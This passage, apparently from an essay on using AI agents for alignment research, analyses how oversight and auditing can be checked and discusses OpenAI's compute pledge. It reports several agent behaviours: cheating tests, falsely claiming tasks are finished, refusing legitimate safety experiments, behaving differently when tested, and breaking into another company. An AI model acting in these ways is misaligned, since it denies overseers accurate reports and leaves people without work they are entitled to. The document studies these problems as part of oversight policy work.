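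Carlsmith places safety assessments partly in this difficult group, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. He and Bowkis and colleagues therefore agree about where the problem is, but they disagree more about how much conceptual work is necessary before agents can help with it. Carlsmith suspects that, for AI at the level of human experts, the amount is small enough for people to do mostly by themselves. Meanwhile, agents could run a huge number of experiments on better ways to evaluate research, and a safety share could pay for them. He considers a shortage of compute, money and staff a serious risk to the whole effort.

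### Agents that work in earnest

A bolder reply is that people don't need to be able to check the research. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, Clymer argues that it is enough for agents to be as earnest as human researchers, who are sometimes biased and eager to please but mostly try to do their jobs. If agents stay this earnest as their work gets harder, the situation is "no worse than if humans performed their research instead".

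He proposes training agents to seek the truth. Graders would score how an agent responds to evidence and whether it identifies important uncertainties. They would use questions on which they have no strong opinions, so they might ask how student loan policy affects university enrollment but not whether guns should be legal. A lab would train several agents under slightly different conditions and have them debate whether to release a model. To test the method, the lab could train agents only on data from before 2020 and see whether they make the discoveries people made later.

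That test is a strength of the proposal because graders can check answers against the historical record instead of relying on their own judgment. However, it works best for discoveries that people have since confirmed. It can't show whether an agent is right about an open question, such as whether a new kind of model is scheming.

The comparison with humans also works better for one agent than for ten thousand, because earnest copies of one model can still all overlook the same flaw. Training the agents under slightly different conditions should help, but they would still share most of their training data. A lab could measure how much the different training helps by giving the agents questions with known answers and counting how often they make the same mistake.

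Earnest agents would also work much faster. Clymer wrote in the discussion that humans would probably be all right if they had a very long time to do safety research, since societies tend to notice and correct their problems. A lab that squeezed decades of research into a few months would leave much less time to notice and correct them.

Critics in the same discussion also argued that many kinds of agent fall between an earnest one and a scheming one, such as an agent with no settled goals or one whose goals change with its surroundings. One critic thought Clymer had misunderstood the complaint that agents produce "slop", meaning work that is subtly bad and hard to tell from good work. The critic found that correcting such work in mathematics or programming could take longer than starting from scratch.

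Another participant distinguished between using agents to speed up research and deferring to their conclusions. Agents that could do week-long machine learning tasks but had no interesting ideas might still make safety work five to ten times faster. A critic answered that more than 90 percent of the work would have to consist of such tasks. By Amdahl's law, the share must be at least 80 percent for a fivefold speedup and at least 90 percent for a tenfold one, before counting the time people spend communicating with agents and fixing their mistakes. Even a fivefold speedup would be very useful, and the lab would not have to let the agents decide whether a model is safe.

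### Training on easier tasks

If people can't reliably grade the hardest research, they could train agents on a similar task that they can grade. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it could then design good new ones. This could plausibly work, because an agent that predicts such results well may have learned a lot about why models lie.

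Bowkis and colleagues object that the agent learns only how models behave on the existing tests. If those tests don't measure honesty well, neither will anything the agent learns from them. The lab also can't check whether the skill has carried over to the hard task, because it would have to grade that task. They are not persuaded by models' success at writing, because people can judge writing fairly well even though it is a fuzzy task.

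A lab could get around part of this by using tasks that experts can grade but non-experts can't, as Bowkis and colleagues suggest. The non-experts would try to judge agents' work with various kinds of help, and the experts' answers would show which kinds worked. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using finished research projects that are too recent for the agents to have seen.

### What AI reviewers can and can't add

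AI could also help people with the grading. Researchers have proposed several methods, known as scalable oversight, that split a hard question into easier ones. In one, called debate, two AI systems argue about a claim until they reach a point that a human judge can settle.

Some of the smaller questions will still be hard. A judge might have to decide how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about a much larger one, and experts could easily disagree. Splitting up the question helps when the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often that is true in alignment research.

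Combining the judges' answers is a separate difficulty. Suppose one judge finds a 5 percent chance that a model hides its goals, and another finds a 5 percent chance that it behaves differently when it detects a test. If the model is dangerous only when both are true, the risk is 0.25 percent if the two are independent and 5 percent if they always occur together. Both judges could be right and the lab would still not know the overall risk. Debate is best suited to arguments whose conclusion follows if every step is correct, and safety assessments rarely take that form.

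An AI reviewer may also share the blind spots of the agent whose work it reads, especially if both are copies of one model. A reviewer from another company would probably do better, though the two models may have learned from much of the same text. As long as people still read the most important results, they can notice recurring mistakes and tell the agents to avoid them.

Planting errors could show what reviewers miss in papers as well as in code. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that one team use an agent to hide errors and a second team use agents to help find them. The share found would reflect only the kinds of errors that someone can think of planting, and the most important errors that occur naturally may be harder to find.

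They also propose having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that contain as much of its information as possible. A second agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the original papers' conclusions, and the new studies would be scored on how accurate those predictions were. If this worked, people would have far less to read. But if the original papers shared a false assumption, the highest-scoring studies would preserve it, because it helps predict those papers' conclusions.

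One commenter, who tests physical AI systems, thought people could supervise more of the assessment than the paper implies. Engineers in that field measure which situations they have tested and keep looking for kinds they have missed. Once they find a failure, they can usually turn it into an ordinary automatic check. The commenter accepted that these methods don't solve the problem of correlated evidence or show whether a proxy is relevant to alignment. The methods would leave people with a narrower set of hard judgments, mostly about models that behave differently when someone is measuring them.

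### The organization around the agents

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that useful automated research depends on building institutional capacity, and that structural barriers limit it more than a lack of intelligence does. This contradicts the assumption in much of this discussion that the solution is a better agent or a better way of supervising one. The paper also criticizes the idea that alignment research will speed up automatically as AI becomes more capable, and so keep pace with the risks. Some researchers and forecasters have concluded from this idea that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

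Shared blind spots give some support to this. A more capable agent can write better tests, but to get tests with different weaknesses, a lab also needs teams that work separately and outsiders with enough access to disagree. Someone must have the authority to delay a release when one of these teams or outsiders finds a problem.

*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) found in experiments that a group of AI agents can have enough information and ability between its members and still fail to act on what they know. Better rules for the group helped more than smarter agents when the rules removed an obstacle that ability alone could not. But several of the situations were artificial, and some of the strategic behavior appeared only in simulations, so the results are weak evidence of how a company would behave.

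More capable agents could take over some of these institutional roles, for example by writing the strongest case against a release, but they could not give themselves the power to stop it. Hiring independent reviewers and establishing their authority might easily take a year, which is the entire critical period on the longer estimate. If a developer waited until the agents were good enough before setting up this review, it would have the assessments long before it had anyone in a position to challenge them.

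## OpenAI's 20 percent pledge, and whether agents make token compliance less likely

OpenAI once had a team meant to act as a check on the rest of the company, and promised a fifth of its computing power to that team's field of work. The team lasted ten months. Research agents played no part in its failure, so the case shows what can go wrong with a safety share when only people carry it out, and which of those problems agents would remove.

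### The promise and the refusals

OpenAI made the promise in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), posted on July 5. Over the next four years, it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. A new team, Superalignment, would lead the work under Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then run it on vast amounts of compute. OpenAI therefore meant to use much of this share on agents eventually, but it didn't have them yet. Leike was pleased with the offer, writing at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount," according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

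Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never got close to 20 percent, based on interviews with about six people who knew its work. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers who needed more in between could ask for "flex" compute, meaning extra GPU time. Executives routinely turned down the team's requests. The team still published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* in December 2023, but one source said that the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. Tech Brew cites a later New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

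Most of Kahn's sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with OpenAI's board to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never went back to work. He had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about compute. One source disagreed about the timing and said the team had lacked compute from the start.

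In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI within days of each other. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Palazzolo reports in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name* that Leike had also wanted more say over the company's work, and that the disagreements had reached a "breaking point". OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people, which Goldman (2024) describes as folding the team into the company's broader research.

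Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't answer his questions. But Leike made his complaint under his own name, and five of the sources supported it.

### A promise with several meanings

It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant a fifth of the 2023 amount every year, or a twentieth every year for four years, or a percent or two at first and nearly everything in the last year. The choice matters a lot when a company is growing. Suppose that OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and doubled the amount each year. Safety's share of its current compute would then be:

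| Meaning of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 1 unit a year, then 17 in year 4 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% |
| A fifth of all compute every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If the team got 1 or 2 percent in its first year, OpenAI fell far short of its pledge under the first and last meanings but was on schedule under the third, which gives it until July 2027 to provide the rest.

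In a 2024 letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, five senators asked OpenAI whether it would keep the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its compute went to safety research. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold the promise "over multiple years", as BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. He did not state how much it had spent so far. Altman then wrote that the 20 percent was for safety efforts "across the entire company", according to NDTV (2024).

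The 2023 post partly supports Altman. In it, OpenAI promised the compute for work on a problem and said it expected many teams to contribute. But it also described the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as separate work it was already doing. Altman's wording doesn't exclude that work, so OpenAI could have counted it toward the pledge.

A law could settle most of this by defining which year's compute it counts, whether an old chip counts as much as a new one, and what work qualifies. It would also need short deadlines, which matter more with agents. A team of 25 people can't do four years of research in the last three months, but a company with enough agents can use a whole year's share of compute in December, and reviewers would then get twelve months of output at once.

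### Allocation, morale and staff

Executives refused the team's requests for compute, which seems to have made the work slow and discouraging and led people to leave. Agents would help with the discouragement and the departures, but not with the refusals that came first.

By August 2024, nearly half of the people who worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) at OpenAI had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). OpenAI was still able to hire. Obsolete's *End of an Era* reports that its total staff grew by nearly 1,000, to 1,700, in about a year. Agents would have made the losses less damaging. When a researcher leaves, much of what they learned goes with them, but a company can start a new agent in seconds, and if it keeps good records, the new agent can read about everything the last one tried.

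Agents also don't get discouraged. If an agent gets a tenth of the compute it needs, it runs a smaller experiment and writes that up. A company could therefore give a safety program far too few resources for years, and the program would still produce reports.

Agents would not solve the problem of refused compute, though, because they run on the same GPUs that OpenAI's executives would not give the team. Managers who refuse compute for a researcher's experiments can refuse it for agents too. They also decide which model the agents use, on which chips, and what questions they work on. A manager could give safety research last year's model and keep the best one for products. Sutskever could at least argue with other executives about these decisions, but an agent has no say in them.

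A legal minimum would take part of the decision away from the managers. It would have done the same for Superalignment without any agents, so the improvement would come from the law and its enforcement.

The case is also mild evidence that safety researchers could use a bigger share of compute, since the 25 people on the Superalignment team wanted more than the 1 or 2 percent they got. But the team never received 20 percent, so we don't know whether it could have used that much. Its members also wanted the compute for experiments they had designed themselves, which are much easier to follow than thousands of agents' projects.

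### Who would raise the alarm

The public learned about the refusals because people resigned and talked. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust" in OpenAI's leadership on AGI. Miles Brundage, the company's senior adviser for AGI readiness, left later in 2024 and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI. His departure was friendlier, and Obsolete reports that OpenAI offered to support his later work, but the company disbanded his team as well.

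A program with a few people and thousands of agents has fewer potential witnesses, because an agent that gets too little compute doesn't resign or call a reporter. If each member of a team had an independent 10 percent chance of speaking out about a serious problem, the chance that at least one would do so is 93 percent for a team of 25 and 41 percent for a team of five. Members of the smaller team would also find it harder to stay anonymous. Kahn's sources did so because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company.

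The 10 percent figure is invented, but it isn't absurdly low. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, who guessed that the nearly 1,400 people who signed the open letter on pacing made up 8 to 10 percent of all staff at the leading labs. Signing a letter with a thousand colleagues is also much easier than accusing one's employer.

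Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. Two of the three had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face that summer. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they believe OpenAI punished them for speaking up about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says it fired them over their handling of sensitive information. The evidence that would settle the dispute isn't public.

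Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, one of the outside groups that examined the break-in. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, and he replied that "talking to METR was my job". Outside auditors depend on employees like him to tell them which records matter and what is missing. All three fired researchers warned that the firings would frighten their former colleagues. If they are right, human staff will raise the alarm less reliably than the events of 2024 suggest.

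A developer could also let its agents report concerns directly to an auditor, and some reports might be useful. But the developer trains the agents, writes their instructions, and can switch off one that reports too many concerns, whereas an employee can still talk after quitting.

### What a million dollars of research proves

At the hourly rates in Chen and colleagues' study, $150 for a researcher and $4 for an agent, $1 million buys about 6,700 researcher hours or 250,000 agent hours, excluding the cost of experiments. That is enough to employ one researcher full-time for a little over three years or to run 28 agents around the clock for a year.

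How much agents help a company that wants to do as little as possible depends on what the law counts. If it counts hours of research, agents make compliance far cheaper than hiring people, who would cost $37.5 million for 250,000 hours. The same is true if it counts papers or experiments. If it counts money or compute, the company still has to spend the full amount, even if it uses agents.

Agents make it much easier to spend the money without trying to do good research. To waste $100 million on human researchers, a company has to recruit hundreds of them, give them managers, and keep them from noticing that nobody uses their work. Many would notice and leave. With agents, one engineer could write a general instruction such as "improve this safety score" and let it run. Large spending on people at least showed that qualified researchers thought the work was worth some years of their time,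 though it never proved that the research was good.

A more likely form of token compliance is a real project that the company chose because it would score well. Agents do best where a program can measure progress, and a company that has to file a report has a strong incentive to give them such problems. It could cut one well-known failure by 60 percent on a public benchmark, then do the same on a second and third, and all the results could be true. Meanwhile, it could neglect the question of whether its newest model behaves differently during tests, since a year of work on that might produce no number to report. An outsider would have trouble calling this token compliance, because the company could truthfully say that it had picked the work its agents do well.

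### When agents only seem to work

Unmotivated people cut corners, and agents have faults that look similar in a report. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time by default, and in 29 percent of samples GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished.

Impossible tasks are an extreme case, but research contains plenty of them. A question can rest on a false assumption, or the method may not work. Suppose a company runs 1,000 projects and 100 of them can't succeed as specified. At GPT-5.5's rate, agents would report 29 of those as finished. A team that wants to know the answers would look for these false results, but a company that wants to fill a report has no reason to. It would even benefit from them, since a finished project looks better than a failed one.

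Newer models seem to do this less, judging by the 135 papers in the trial by Lee and colleagues. But each model wrote only 15 of them, so although GPT-6 Astra made a single false claim, its true rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 30 percent. The tasks also differ too much to compare these numbers with the coding figures.

Agents might also refuse some safety work. Safety researchers often have to do things that look bad out of context, such as training a small model to lie so that they can test a lie detector on it. A model trained to turn down harmful requests could refuse this too, or do a milder version that teaches less. An open refusal does little harm if someone who cares about the project sees it and rephrases the request. In a program that nobody follows closely, the work would drift toward tasks the agents accept without objection, and the most uncomfortable experiments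 would not get done. A regulator could ask for the number of refusals by type of task.

### Readers and auditors

The AI Futures Project's rule that companies must publish their safety work would prevent them from publishing flattering results and withholding the rest. KultureGeek's *OpenAI accusé d'autocensure*, a French report based on leaks, describes complaints of this kind about OpenAI's economic research. At least two members of that team resigned, and one, Tom Cunningham, thought the team had become an instrument of propaganda. This account is second-hand and concerns jobs rather than alignment, but here too, outsiders heard about the problem because people left.

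A company using agents could fully comply with the publication rule and still make an awkward result hard for outsiders to find, by publishing it under a dull title among 10,000 others. Publication works best if the company must also state which twenty results it considers most important and which ones count against its own models, since readers could then check whether the list was honest.

Auditors are the other obvious remedy, and OpenAI's November 2026 agreements give an idea of how many there are. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed with four organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, partly to meet its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's first assessment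 will last six weeks, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Six people working full time for four months have about 3,800 hours. If they spent all of that time reviewing agents' projects, at five hours each, they could review 768. At $500 per project, the price in the earlier example, those projects would have cost the company $384,000 to produce. The hypothetical developer that owed $800 million of computing could produce about two thousand times as many. Apollo's team also has other work, since its task is to find out whether OpenAI's models could covertly act against their developers and whether anyone would notice.

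However, an auditor who only wants to detect token compliance can estimate the proportion of worthless work well from a random sample of projects. Six people could review a hundred projects in about two weeks, at five hours per project. If half of all the projects were filler, the sample would almost certainly contain between 40 and 60 filler projects. This only requires that the auditors draw the sample themselves, from a complete list, after the work is finished. A shortage of auditors is therefore a much smaller obstacle to catching token compliance than to verifying the results.

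Access could be the harder problem. Altman had promised evaluators employee-level access, but by thezvi's account of the agreements, they can't read the company's internal messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. METR's work covers less than METR had proposed. None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which would include a pledged share of compute.

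Some of the terms are better. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't object to a finding just because it is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. If an employee tells Apollo something it can't establish independently, Apollo may publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined.

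The AI Futures Project expects companies to pressure the people who assess them, and thinks it is difficult to build an institution that withstands this. It also suggests that whistleblower interviews, legal protection for whistleblowers, and harsh penalties for companies might together be enough to verify how a company divides its compute. This approach would have suited the Superalignment case well, because the whole team knew about the refusals. It would be less useful for a program that two engineers run with 5,000 agents.

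### Counting results that someone uses

If inputs prove so little, a regulator could instead count results that outsiders have replicated or that a developer has adopted. Replication is easier to organize, since agents can do much of the rerunning. It would catch false claims of completed work but not a company that works only on easy problems, because a well-measured result on an unimportant question still replicates.

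Adoption is a better sign that a result matters, but the company decides what to adopt. It could adopt 50 trivial changes to its training data and report 50 successes. Adoption by a rival is harder to arrange and would mean more, but it takes time. Superalignment's paper on weak teachers and strong students came out in December 2023, and Wen and colleagues at another company built on it in their experiment with nine agents more than two years later. A regulator counting adopted results at the end of 2024 might have missed one of the team's most useful pieces of work.

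Counting successes would also discourage the research that most needs protection. Someone who spends a year testing whether a monitoring method can fail, and finds that it doesn't, has changed nothing in the product. A regulator could still give credit for this work if outside experts had agreed beforehand that the question was worth asking. The experts would need only minutes to read a page or two about each proposal, and the agents could then do the research without them. The company could no longer choose only the questions that suit it.

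### Why agents might make compliance more sincere

Companies that neglect safety research have often had a good excuse, because few people can do it and they are in high demand. Agents weaken that excuse. A company with 38,000 agents on other work can hardly claim that it had no one to run a safety experiment, so if it doesn't run one, outsiders can say that it chose not to.

Cheap agent labor also makes token compliance less tempting, at least under a rule that counts compute. The hypothetical developer has to spend its $800 million whether or not the research is any good. Good research also needs people to choose the questions and check the answers. A hundred of them at $1 million a year each would add $100 million, or an eighth, to the bill. Without them, the company would get almost nothing for its $800 million, and even executives with little interest in alignment would rather have models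 that don't lie to customers about the work they've done.

This is the best argument that agents would make token compliance less common, and it probably holds for companies that are indifferent to safety. It is weaker for companies whose capabilities teams want the same hundred people, because the company then loses whatever those people would have built, which is worth much more than their salaries. Something similar may have happened with GPUs at OpenAI. Kahn doesn't report why the executives refused the team's requests, but if they wanted the compute for other work, agents would have given them no reason to change their minds.

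Auditors can use agents too. For $100,000 they could buy 25,000 hours of agents' time and use it to examine every project on a company's list before drawing their own sample. The AI Futures Project already proposes automated auditors that would review all of a company's AI research for signs that the company had trained models to underperform on tests. Searching for filler suits agents fairly well, because a person can often confirm what they find in minutes. If an agent reports that 600 projects tested the same idea on the same dataset, the auditor only has to open a few of them. Auditors would need their own compute and models. OpenAI is supplying the tools and compute for some of its assessments, but an auditor shouldn't have to rely on a company's own model to find out whether the company is cheating.

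Agents leave better records than people do, and some of the most useful records take no expertise to read. A list of all Superalignment's compute requests, showing how much it asked for and how much it got, would have exposed the refusals within a quarter. A law could require the same list from a company that uses agents, including projects that its safety researchers specified but that never got compute.
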